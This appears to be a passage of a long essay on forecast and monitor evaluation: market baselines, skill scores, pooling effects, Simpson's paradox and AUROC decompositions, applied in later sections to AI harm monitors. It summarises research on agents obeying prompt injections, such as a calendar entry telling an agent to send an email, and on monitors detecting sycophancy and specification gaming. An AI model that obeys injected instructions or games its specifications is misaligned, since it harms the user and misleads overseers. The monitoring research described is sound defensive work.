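Dominus asked what index a forecaster would get by copying every price. Copying the price on the due date would give an adjusted score of zero, because ForecastBench uses that price to measure difficulty. On 11 August 2026, that score corresponded to an index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3. But forecasters see an older price, whose Brier score is worse by 0.0076, so copying it would give an index of (1 − √0.0845) × 100 = 70.9.

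| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price improved the test models' scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored even better by copying the price unchanged. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than copying the market price would have.

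This arithmetic is sound, but one of the headline claims is overstated. Dominus writes that 442 of 527 forecasters scored significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for multiple tests. The tests used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Against the price they were shown, fewer forecasters would have scored significantly worse, and the strongest might have demonstrably beaten it.

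Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the newer price. Dominus considers it fair to leave these two uncorrected because other people had singled them out beforehand. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had come top on many of the same questions.

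A high correlation with the market doesn't prove that a system copied it, because two good forecasters will often agree. The system's written reasoning can be better evidence. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. Its explanations listed market prices as a main source. Such a system may be useful to someone without access to the market, but it has no skill relative to the market.

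Betting profits are a more direct sign of an advantage. The Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch, a startup whose AI bets when its estimate differs from the market price, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi. One developer at a rival firm turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These successes show that AI-assisted traders can make money, but not how often they do, because the number who tried is unknown.

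### The market as a moving baseline

A market price reflects what traders know and changes as they learn more, so a fair comparison uses the price at the time of the forecast. Suppose that a month before an election, a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and the market price implies 55%. If the candidate wins, the model's Brier score is 0.16 and the price's is 0.20. On the last day the price implies 97%, which scores 0.0009, but by then traders have had another month of news.

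*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares model forecasts with two market prices. One is the closing price, which it treats as an upper bound on what the human crowd could achieve. The other is the last price before each model's training cutoff. If nobody had placed a bet by then, the baseline is the market's opening probability, an uninformed forecast that is 50% unless the market's creator changed it.

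In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's forecasts on 208 questions from the prediction market Manifold contained useful information, with an AUROC of 0.68, but their Brier score was 0.273, worse than always answering 50%.

Two newer benchmarks build the moving price into their scoring. *ForecastGym* (2026) replays past events and compares each forecast with the latest price available at that point in the replay. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) takes the difference between two logarithmic scores:

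advantage = ln(model's probability for the actual outcome) − ln(market's probability for it)

In the election example, the model's advantage is ln(0.60/0.55) = 0.09 if the candidate wins and ln(0.40/0.45) = −0.12 if the candidate loses. A model that copies the market always has an advantage of zero. The benchmark treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% to prevent infinite penalties.

Paleka and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline because a claim that a model "matches human forecasters" can be circular, since those people's forecasts may be in its training data or in the pages it retrieves. If the score is the model's edge over the crowd, the model gains nothing by copying the crowd's forecast, so researchers can safely show it the market price. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) solves the problem by hiding the price. In its tests, every model that could see the price moved towards it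 without reliably beating it, so a comparison with visible prices would have measured copying. Hiding the price is better for testing how well a model gathers and weighs evidence, but a test of whether the model would add anything for a user who already follows the market works better with the price visible.

Adding a market baseline doesn't change how two systems rank on the same questions because, as the preprint *Beyond Brier* points out, it subtracts the same amount from every forecaster's score on a given question. It does make a score of zero mean that a forecaster matched the market, a reference point that a leaderboard of raw scores lacks.

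### Coin flips and rare events

The choice of questions can matter as much as the baseline. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions, which have a base rate of 50%, and 50 questions about rare events, which have a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but only gives the base rate for the coin flips. Another knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better than the base rate on the coin flips. The baseline in the skill column is the correct base rate for each kind of question.

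| Forecaster | Brier score, coin flips | Brier score, rare events | Average | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.16 |
| Better on coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 | 0.34 |

When scores are averaged over all 100 questions, an expert who predicts 50 rare events perfectly but has no skill on 50 coin flips ranks below one who has a skill of 0.40 on the coin flips and none on the rare events. The constant forecast loses over five times as much on a coin flip as on a rare event, so the coin flips leave much more room for improvement. Converting the average into a skill score doesn't change the ranking. Calculating skill separately for each kind of question and then averaging reverses it: the first expert gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50, and the second gets (0.40 + 0)/2 = 0.20.

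The logarithmic score reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it, since the base-rate forecast loses an average of 1 bit on a coin flip and 0.29 bits on a question about a rare event. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together. A separate skill score for rare events would be more useful than any of these three averaged over all questions to someone who mainly wants warning of rare disasters.

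ForecastBench has a similar mixture. Dominus found that half of the benchmark's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered the outcomes nearly certain. Forecasters did best relative to the market on questions priced close to 50%.

### Forecasts about AI

Forecasts of AI progress need a different baseline, because a benchmark score has no base rate. The simplest choice is persistence, which predicts that next year's score will equal this year's. A stronger baseline extends the recent trend.

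Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 60% last year and is 70% now, an expert predicts 75% for next year, and the result is 82%. The expert is off by 7 points. Persistence, which predicts 70% again, is off by 12, and the trend, which predicts 80%, is off by 2. Measured by absolute error, the expert's skill is 1 − 7/12 = 0.42 relative to persistence and 1 − 7/2 = −2.5 relative to the trend. An expert who expects progress to continue but slow down can easily beat persistence and lose to the trend.

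Experts have recently underestimated AI progress. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked old predictions of the best AI scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension). Domain experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that AI systems achieved by June 2025, and superforecasters had underestimated progress even more. In another study by the institute, most biosecurity experts expected AI to reach a capability threshold no earlier than 2030, but AI reached it in early 2025.

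These figures point to a bias, but they aren't a skill score. Giving the right result a 25% probability is poor if there were only two possible results, but much better than an even spread if there were ten. A skill score would also need the probability that persistence or a trend gave to the same results. Persistence would presumably have done worse than the experts, since it assumes no progress. Comparing the experts with a trend would be more interesting, but the three probabilities aren't enough to show which did better.

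ForecastBench offers a small test of trend forecasts, because it published dates on which a straight line through the best models' scores would reach the superforecasters' score.

| Forecast made | Questions | Projected parity | 95% interval | Reported parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Dataset | June 2026 | Nov 2025 – Apr 2027 | May 2026 |
| October 2025 | Market | March 2026 | Mar 2025 – Dec 2028 | by July 2026 |
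| October 2025 | All | November 2026 | Dec 2025 – Jan 2028 | "likely" by July 2026 |
| March 2026 | All | May 2027 | Apr 2026 – May 2028 | "likely" by July 2026 |

The October projections were off by about four months at most, whereas a persistence forecast would have predicted no parity. The March projection was made closer to the event but missed by about ten months. Part of the change in the projected date came from switching to the Brier Index, because a straight-line trend on one scale is curved on the other. On the old scale, the March projection was two months earlier.

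All four intervals contain the reported date, but each is over a year wide and the forecasts all concern the same race, so they count as little more than one success for the trend. At least on this benchmark, the race also settled a disagreement that Bastani and colleagues recount. The statistician Nate Silver had expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had expected it to need one or two.

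Developers can also forecast how often a new model will misbehave once it is in use, and compare the forecast with the rate they later observe. A natural persistence baseline is the previous model's rate. Suppose tests before launch predict misbehaviour in 1 of 10,000 conversations, the previous model misbehaved in 1 of 2,000, and the new model turns out to misbehave in 1 of 4,000:

| | Rate per 10,000 | Error as a difference | Error as a ratio |
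|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2.5 | | |
| Forecast from tests | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 times too low |
| Previous model's rate | 5 | 2.5 | 2 times too high |

The forecast has a skill of 1 − 1.5/2.5 = 0.40 when errors are measured as differences, but 1 − ln 2.5/ln 2 = −0.32 when they are measured as ratios on a logarithmic scale. Ratios are usually the better choice for rare misbehaviour, because the difference between a forecast of zero and a low rate is always small.

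The observed rate is also uncertain, because the monitor may miss some misbehaviour. If it catches only half, the new model's true rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the rate forecast from tests. Each model also yields only one forecast of its overall rate, however many conversations the developer checks. The developer therefore needs many models, or separate forecasts for many kinds of misbehaviour, to tell whether the tests have predictive skill.

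## How pooling unlike settings creates or hides skill

In 1887 H. A. Hazen complained that Finley's results mixed districts with many tornadoes and districts with few. Skill scores don't solve this problem. If a test combines settings with different base rates, a system can get a positive score by recognising which setting each case comes from, even if it can't tell harmful cases from harmless ones within any one setting.

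In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) showed how large this effect can be. Thomas Hamill, a NOAA researcher, had become suspicious when a standard measure rated some five-day wind forecasts as much more skilful than experience suggested.

### Two unpredictable islands

Hamill and Juras imagined a planet covered by ocean except for two small islands. Nobody can predict the weather on either, so the best possible forecast is the island's long-run climate. Daily maximum temperatures average +α on island 1 and −α on island 2, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The event to forecast is a daily maximum above zero.

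Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each value of α. For each day's forecast, they drew 100 random temperatures from the island's own climate and used the share above zero as the forecast probability. The draws didn't depend on that day's weather, so the forecasts' skill should have been zero. But when they pooled the two islands, the scores rose as the difference between the climates grew.

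The values below follow from their set-up if the forecaster states each island's exact probability every day. The equitable threat score needs a yes-or-no forecast, so it uses one random temperature a day.

| α | Chance of event, island 1 | Chance of event, island 2 | Brier skill | AUROC | Equitable threat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
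| 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The apparent skill comes from the pooled baseline. The event happens on half of all days across the two islands, so the baseline forecast is 50% on both and has a Brier score of 0.25. With α = 1, a forecaster who states 84% on island 1 and 16% on island 2 scores 0.134. This is much better than the baseline, but it requires knowing only how often the event happens on each island. In Murphy's decomposition, the difference between the islands counts as resolution.

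Pooling also makes it harder to tell good forecasters from poor ones. With α = 2, a forecaster with no skill on either island has a pooled Brier skill of 0.91. One who achieves half the possible improvement on each island gets 0.96, so a difference of 0.5 in local skill shrinks to 0.04.

### Three ways to compute the Brier skill score

Hamill and Juras compare three ways of calculating the Brier skill score when the cases fall into several strata (subsets such as islands, seasons or deployment settings). In the table, B is the system's Brier score and b is the base rate. A subscript k marks the value for one stratum, and the averages weight each stratum by its number of cases.

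| Method | Formula |
|---|---|
| Pooled baseline | 1 − B / [b(1 − b)] |
| Baseline per stratum | 1 − B / average of b_k(1 − b_k) |
| Average of per-stratum skill | average of (1 − B_k / [b_k(1 − b_k)]) |

The first is the conventional method. The other two give zero for the islands, apart from sampling error, because they compare each forecast with the local base rate.

The second and third methods differ in how much each stratum counts. Slides by Hamill and Juras illustrate this with two places where a forecaster gives heavy rain a 5% chance and it stays dry. The local base rate is 5% in the first place, so the forecast has no skill there. In the second it is 25%, so the skill is 1 − 0.05²/0.25² = 0.96. Adding up the squared errors before dividing, as the second method does, gives

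1 − (0.05² + 0.05²) / (0.05² + 0.25²) = 0.92

The average of 0 and 0.96 is only 0.48. The second place dominates the combined score because its baseline has a much larger error. In general, the second method weights each stratum's skill by its number of cases times b_k(1 − b_k). The factor b_k(1 − b_k) is largest when the base rate is 50% and close to zero when the event is rare.

The paper's second experiment shows the same uneven weighting in the equitable threat score. The event is now a temperature above 2, and the average temperature on both islands is zero. Forecasts on island 1 are still random, but those on island 2 have a correlation of 0.9 with the weather. Hamill and Juras then raised the standard deviation of temperatures on island 2 from 1 to 3 without changing the correlation.

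| | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Event frequency, island 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Event frequency, island 2 | 2.9% | 26% |
| Score, island 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Score, island 2 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Score of the pooled table | 0.19 | 0.50 |

When the event was about equally common on both islands, the pooled score was close to the average of the two islands' scores. When it became common on island 2, that island supplied nearly all of the hits, and the failure on island 1 barely lowered the pooled score. If the good forecasts had been on island 1, pooling would have hidden them. Hamill and Juras say that overestimates of skill are more common in practice.

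### Real rainfall forecasts and the paper's advice

Hamill and Juras found the same effect in real weather forecasts. They scored 25 winters of forecasts for the contiguous United States on whether they correctly predicted more than 5 mm of rain in a day. The equitable threat score was about 0.415 when they pooled every place and day into one table. It was about 0.28 when they sorted the places into six groups by how often such rain fell, scored each group separately and averaged the results. The forecasts did best in the south-east and along the west coast, where this much rain was more common, and these regions had a disproportionate influence on the pooled score.

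CAWCR's guide says that the equitable threat score allows fairer comparisons between wet and dry climates because it subtracts the hits expected by chance. The comparison is fairer only if the evaluator calculates those hits separately for each climate. Using a single table for the whole country means assuming that chance hits are equally likely everywhere.

Hamill and Juras recommend calculating scores separately for strata with similar base rates, and taking a weighted average if a single number is necessary. They also suggest choosing an event that is equally common everywhere, such as rainfall in the top tenth for each place, though they concede that this may not answer the original question. A developer can't redefine harm in this way, but can build a test with the same share of harmful cases in every setting, so that recognising the setting doesn't improve the skill score.

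Separate scores need enough cases in each stratum, as CAWCR's guide also stresses. The base rate of a small stratum is uncertain, and if the evaluator estimates it from the same cases being scored, the baseline fits those cases too well and the system's skill looks too low. Hamill and Juras also advise evaluators to describe their calculations in full, and to check that a forecast of the local base rate scores zero before scoring anything else. For a monitor, the evaluator can do this check by running the scoring code on a dummy system that outputs the base rate of each case's setting.

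### A monitor in chat and agent work

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 1,000 chats, of which 1% are harmful, and 1,000 agent sessions, of which 30% are harmful. The monitor assigns every chat a 1% chance of harm and every agent session a 30% chance. These are just the base rates, so it has no skill in either setting.

Its Brier score is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 on chats and 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 on agent sessions, for an average of 0.110. The pooled base rate is 15.5%, so the pooled baseline scores 0.155 × 0.845 = 0.131. The monitor's pooled skill is therefore

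1 − 0.110 / 0.131 = 0.16

For the AUROC, the 310 harmful and 1,690 harmless cases make 523,900 pairs.

| Harmful case from | Harmless case from | Pairs | Correctly ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent work | Chat | 300 × 990 = 297,000 | all |
| Agent work | Agent work | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | half (ties) |
| Chat | Chat | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | half (ties) |
| Chat | Agent work | 10 × 700 = 7,000 | none |

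The pooled AUROC is (297,000 + 105,000 + 4,950) / 523,900 = 0.78. Yes-or-no scores have the same problem. Flagging every agent session and no chats catches 97% of the harmful cases with a false-alarm rate of 41%, which gives a pooled Peirce score of 0.55. Within each setting, this rule gives every case the same answer, so its Peirce score is zero.

The next table compares the three ways of computing Brier skill for this monitor and for two others that have some real skill in one setting.

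| Skill in chat | Skill in agent work | Pooled baseline | Baseline per stratum | Average skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Using a separate baseline for each stratum removes the false skill but hides most of a monitor's skill on chats. Even perfect predictions for chats would raise the score only to 0.05, because agent work has 95% of the weight.

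The average gives both settings equal weight here, but a very low score in one setting can dominate it. If a monitor gave every chat an 18% chance of harm, its skill on chats would be −2.9, because the baseline's error on such a rare event is tiny. If its skill in agent work were 0.60, its average skill would be about −1.2. A combined score that used a separate baseline for each setting would be 0.44. Neither number describes the monitor well, so a developer should always publish the skill for each setting next to any combined figure.

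### Pairs within and across settings

Pooling can also make a good monitor look mediocre. Suppose a test has two settings of equal size, and half of the cases in each are harmful. In both settings, the monitor gives every harmful case a higher score than every harmless one. But it is generally more suspicious in the second setting:

| | Harmless cases | Harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 |
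| Setting 2 | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.9 |

The monitor ranks 12 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. In all four misranked pairs, the harmful case comes from setting 1 and the harmless one from setting 2. A separate threshold for each setting would divide the harmful cases from the harmless ones perfectly, but no single threshold can do so across both settings.

One identity explains both the false skill and the hidden skill. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, write the pooled AUROC as a weighted average over every combination of groups:

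pooled AUROC = sum over all a and b of (share of harmful cases from a) × (share of harmless cases from b) × AUROC(a, b)

AUROC(a, b) is the probability that a random harmful case from group a gets a higher score than a random harmless case from group b. In the example with equal settings, each of the four combinations has weight 1/4, so the result is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. For the chat-and-agent monitor, 57% of the weight is on pairs of a harmful agent session and a harmless chat, all of which the monitor orders correctly just by recognising the setting.

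Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, uses a shorter version:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within strata + (1 − λ) × AUROC across strata

where λ is the share of pairs whose two cases come from the same stratum. A score that depends only on the stratum gives tied scores to every pair within it, so its AUROC within strata is exactly 0.5. In the chat-and-agent test, λ is 0.42 and the AUROC across settings is 0.98, which again gives 0.78.

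λ shrinks as the number of strata grows. With 100 strata of equal size and equal base rates, it is 1%. Bulut studied predictions of whether a language model will solve a maths problem, where each problem is a stratum. If a test includes only one attempt at each problem, λ is zero, and a pooled AUROC includes no comparison between a good and a bad attempt at the same problem.

Running each task several times doesn't help much if the evaluator still pools the attempts. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, examined tests in which AI agents tried the same tasks several times. More than 99.93% of the pairs compared in the pooled AUROC involved different tasks or different agents. A predictor given only each agent's failure rate on each task reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, but it scored 0.5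 on attempts by the same agent at the same task. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) also warns that its deception scores partly measured which prompt had produced the reply, because it pooled different prompts, some of which asked for falsehoods.

Pooling can reverse the ranking of two systems. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) gives this risk as a reason for averaging its results over four parts of a benchmark instead of pooling them. In the chat-and-agent test, suppose a second monitor ranks cases perfectly within each setting but scores every chat higher than every agent session. It orders 9,900 + 210,000 + 7,000 pairs correctly, for a pooled AUROC of 0.43. By that measure it looks worse than chance, and much worse than the monitor that only recognises the setting.

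### Toxicity classifiers

Comparing groups can also show which kind of error a system makes. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) developed such comparisons for Perspective, Google Jigsaw's service for scoring the toxicity of online comments. An early version of Perspective had learned to associate words such as "gay" with abuse because they often appeared in abusive comments.

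For each identity group, Borkan and colleagues calculate three AUROCs. "Background" means all comments outside the group.

| Name | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | the classifier can't tell them apart within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the background | the group | false alarms on harmless comments about the group |
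| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | the background | missed abuse about the group |

These and the AUROC within the background are the four terms of the pair identity for two groups. Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective on 77,000 artificial sentences covering 50 identity terms. The developers had trained the later version on additional harmless comments containing the affected words.

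| Term | Version | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | early | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| homosexual | later | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| gay | early | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| gay | later | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| straight | early | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| straight | later | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The early version was almost perfect at separating toxic from harmless sentences that contained the word "homosexual". But harmless sentences with the word usually scored higher than toxic sentences without it. A report that gave only the AUROC within each group would not have shown this.

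A pooled AUROC would barely have shown it either. If each term appears in 2% of the sentences, about 2% of all pairs combine a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" with a toxic one from the background. A BPSN AUC of 0.43 instead of 1 therefore lowers the pooled AUROC by only about 0.01.

Kallus and Zhou found a similar gap in criminal justice. They trained a model on records of US defendants to separate people who didn't reoffend from those who committed a violent offence within two years. The model rated Black defendants who didn't reoffend as safer than white defendants who reoffended violently in only 60% of pairs, but it rated white defendants who didn't reoffend as safer than Black defendants who reoffended violently in 81%. The AUROCs calculated within each race don't show this disadvantage to Black defendants, because the AUROC was slightly higher among them (0.74) than among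 white defendants (0.70).

### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox is the statistical puzzle in which a pattern in every group disappears or reverses when someone combines the groups. In this invented example, developers test two monitors on different mixtures of harmful cases:

| | Harmful chats caught | Harmful agent sessions caught | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) |
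| Monitor B | 720 of 900 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |

Monitor A has the higher detection rate in both settings but the lower rate overall, because most of its test cases came from the harder setting.

Testing both monitors on the same cases prevents this reversal for detection rates, because each setting then has the same weight for both monitors. AUROC can still reverse, as happened with the chat-and-agent monitors, because it also depends on comparisons between cases from different settings.

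The islands are a related case, in which forecasts and weather are unrelated on each island but strongly related in the pooled data. *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*, a conference abstract by Hamill and Juras, describes the inflated scores as an example of Simpson's paradox. Their paper also cites the statistician William Cochran, who warned in 1954 against combining two-by-two tables if the probability of the event might differ between them. Simpson's 1951 condition for combining tables was stricter, because even with equal base rates, the combined table can mislead if the forecasts are more skilful in some groups than in others.

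### When the pooled score is the right one

A forecaster who knows that one island is warm and the other cold does know more than someone who states 50% for both. In his slides, Hamill considers the objection that the conventional method merely uses a different definition of climate and that its scores are correct by that definition. He replies that people can calculate scores this way but shouldn't, because they will draw the wrong conclusions about forecasting skill.

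His reply is right when whoever relies on the system's output already knows the setting. A developer, for example, knows whether a case is a chat or an agent session without using a monitor. The reply is weaker when the system has to discover the stratum, such as whether an anonymous user is a professional criminal. Identifying such users would be useful even if the system couldn't tell which of their messages were harmful.

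Of the 1.8 million real comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, 8% were toxic overall, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. A classifier could therefore improve its pooled score by treating every mention of homosexuality as a sign of toxicity, but this would be unfair to people who discuss the subject harmlessly.

The choice between pooled and separate scores also depends on how people will use the system. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026) compares the two for software that checks whether people do physical exercises correctly, and concludes that neither is always the right measure for deployment. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, one practical reason is that knowing which tasks are difficult helps a developer decide where to spend computing power, but deciding whether to stop an agent partway through a task requires signs that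 this particular attempt is failing.

For a monitor, the pooled score is appropriate when one threshold or one review queue serves all settings. Suppose reviewers have time to read 300 of the 2,000 cases in the chat-and-agent test. They can take either the 300 highest-scoring cases overall, breaking ties at random, or the top 150 from each setting.

| Monitor | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within each setting | Harmful cases found, one queue | Harmful cases found, two queues |
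|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises only the setting | 0.78 | 0.50 | 90 | about 47 |
| Perfect within settings, but scores chats higher | 0.43 | 1.00 | 10 | 160 |

With a shared queue, the monitor that only recognises the setting finds nine times as many harmful cases as the second monitor, which fills the queue with chats that are almost all harmless. The pooled AUROC ranks the monitors correctly for a shared queue but incorrectly for separate queues. The second monitor's scores contain much more information, though, and separate queues are enough to use it.

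A pooled score also applies only to the mix of settings in the test. If agent sessions made up 10% of the cases instead of half, the monitor that recognises only the setting would have a pooled AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.78.

Even with a shared queue, the baseline should use the setting. Reading agent sessions first would also find about 90 harmful cases, and it requires no monitor. A developer who wants to show that a monitor improves on this rule should compare the monitor's pooled AUROC with 0.78, the AUROC of the setting alone, not with 0.5.

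## Breaking monitor results down by setting and cause

A developer who reports results by stratum has to choose the strata. The developer already knows some facts about a case when the monitor checks it, such as the product, the language, the tools the agent can use and the length of the session. The developer learns other facts only later, such as what kind of misbehaviour occurred, how severe it was and whether the model obeyed a malicious instruction.

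| | Known when the monitor decides | Known only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | product, language, tools, session length | kind of misbehaviour, severity, whether the model complied |
| Uses | separate thresholds, review queues or monitors; a fair baseline | finding out what the monitor misses and what to train it on |
| Rates available | all of them | usually only the detection rate |

A developer can set a lower threshold for agents that can send money than for a chat window, but can't set a lower one for sabotage than for flattery, because that would require knowing which cases are sabotage before the monitor scores them. Harmless cases also have no severity, so a "severe harm" stratum contains only harmful cases, and it's impossible to calculate a false-alarm rate or a skill score for it.

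Harmless cases can also be divided into kinds. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual prompt classifier, separates "boundary" false alarms, on prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about chemical weapons treaties, from "baseline" false alarms, on ordinary traffic. The two need different training data, and a single false-alarm rate doesn't show which kind a classifier produces.

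Some important strata go unrecorded, a problem Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named "hidden stratification" in 2020. They found that a classifier for collapsed lungs did much worse on X-rays without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the classifier did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

### Exposure and commitment

An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across a prompt injection, which it can obey or ignore. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) distinguishes *exposure*, where injected text is present, from *commitment*, where the model goes on to take the unsafe action. A monitor that detects only exposure can appear to predict commitment.

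The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions. In one case, the user asks when the next yoga class is, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to send an email first. Sinha combined 40 tasks with six attacks and also included the 40 tasks without an attack. Sinha counted a case as unsafe if the first tool the model called was on that attack's list of unsafe tools.

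| Cases | Number |
|---|---|
| Clean (no injected text) | 40 |
| Exposed, model acted safely | 99 |
| Exposed, model acted unsafely | 141 |

Sinha trained a simple probe on the model's activations to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the other 139, which comprised 99 safe exposed cases, in which the model ignored the injection, and 40 clean ones. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.736. Its AUROC was 1.000 for separating safe exposed cases from clean ones, but only 0.629 for separating unsafe cases from safe exposed ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the model acted, but also all 99 safe exposed cases and 18 of the 40 clean ones.

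Like any pooled AUROC, the 0.736 depends on the mix of cases. With 240 clean cases instead of 40, the same probe would have scored about 0.89.

Monitor results also depend on timing. Another monitor, which read a text description of the activations, scored 0.934 at separating unsafe from safe exposed cases. When Sinha excluded the step at which the model acted, the score fell to 0.556, close to chance. Most of the monitor's apparent ability to predict unsafe cases came from that step, when a simple check of the tool call would have been enough.

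Sinha then trained new monitors on only the exposed cases, using the two steps before the action. A logistic probe on the activations scored 0.853 and a classifier using only word frequencies in the visible text scored 0.855, so the activations gave no advantage. When Sinha kept all cases from the same user task together, so that no task appeared in both training and testing, the probe fell to 0.795 and the word-frequency classifier to 0.780. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a similar precaution, keeping a harmful prompt, its harmless counterpart and all their translations in the same part of the data.

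Sinha repeated the experiment with two other models of similar size. The figures in brackets are for tests that kept similar tasks together.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed cases | 240 | 480 | 480 |
| of which unsafe | 141 | 167 | 201 |
| Simple probe trained on all cases: exposure | 1.000 | 0.282 | 0.957 |
| Same probe: commitment, before the action | 0.672 | 0.835 | 0.785 |
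| Logistic probe trained on exposed cases: commitment | 0.853 (0.795) | 0.896 (0.856) | 0.912 (0.905) |
| Word frequencies, same training cases: commitment | 0.855 (0.780) | 0.945 (0.806) | 0.921 (0.905) |

On Mistral, the probe trained on all cases gave safe exposed cases lower scores than clean ones. Sinha points out that 313 of the 353 negatives there were exposed cases, which could teach a probe to associate injected text with safety. But the share was almost the same for OLMo, where the probe scored safe exposed cases higher than clean ones, as expected, so the share can't be the full explanation.

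The jump from 0.629 to 0.853 reflects a better type of probe and a different time window as well as the change in training cases. It therefore supports a weaker claim than Sinha's conclusion that the choice of training cases is the main obstacle to predicting commitment. With the simple probe and the same window, retraining on exposed cases raised the AUROC from 0.672 to 0.763 on Qwen, but only from 0.785 to 0.792 on OLMo. A fairer test would train the logistic probe on both sets of cases.

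There is reason to report exposure and commitment separately even if that conclusion is wrong. Sinha cites Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), who built a detector that separated their constructed situations perfectly but flagged none of the 143 contexts in which the model then acted unsafely. Qwen showed a similar gap when Sinha asked it to rate each case. It scored 0.985 at recognising exposure but 0.615 at predicting its own compliance.

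An exposure detector is the right tool for quarantining suspicious web pages but a poor one for deciding when to interrupt an agent. The retrained monitors aren't ready to make that decision either. To catch 90% of unsafe cases, the logistic probe would have to flag 34% of the safe exposed cases. Its AUROC also dropped to 0.572 on attacks with different wording, although the simple probe did better, at 0.756. All three models have about seven billion parameters, all the tasks come from one benchmark, and no attacker was trying to fool the monitor. Sinha didn't measure how often the retrained monitors would flag clean cases.

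### Kinds of misbehaviour

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair has one response that misbehaves and one harmless response to the same task, which makes it possible to give a false-alarm rate for each kind of misbehaviour. There are three kinds:

- safety violations, such as harmful advice or insecure code
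- sycophancy, which here means dropping a correct answer because the prompt suggests a wrong one
- specification gaming, which means exploiting a loophole to appear successful

The table gives the miss rate and then the false-alarm rate for four of the monitors, none of them recent, when they answered only yes or no.

| Monitor | Safety violations | Sycophancy | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
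| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

Yang and colleagues call safety violations the easiest kind to detect, judging by miss rates across all their monitors. GPT-4o-mini is a clear exception, since it missed almost half of them. The other three caught most safety violations, but they also raised false alarms on 40% to 52% of the harmless responses to the same tasks. The Peirce score, which is one minus both error rates, gives a different picture:

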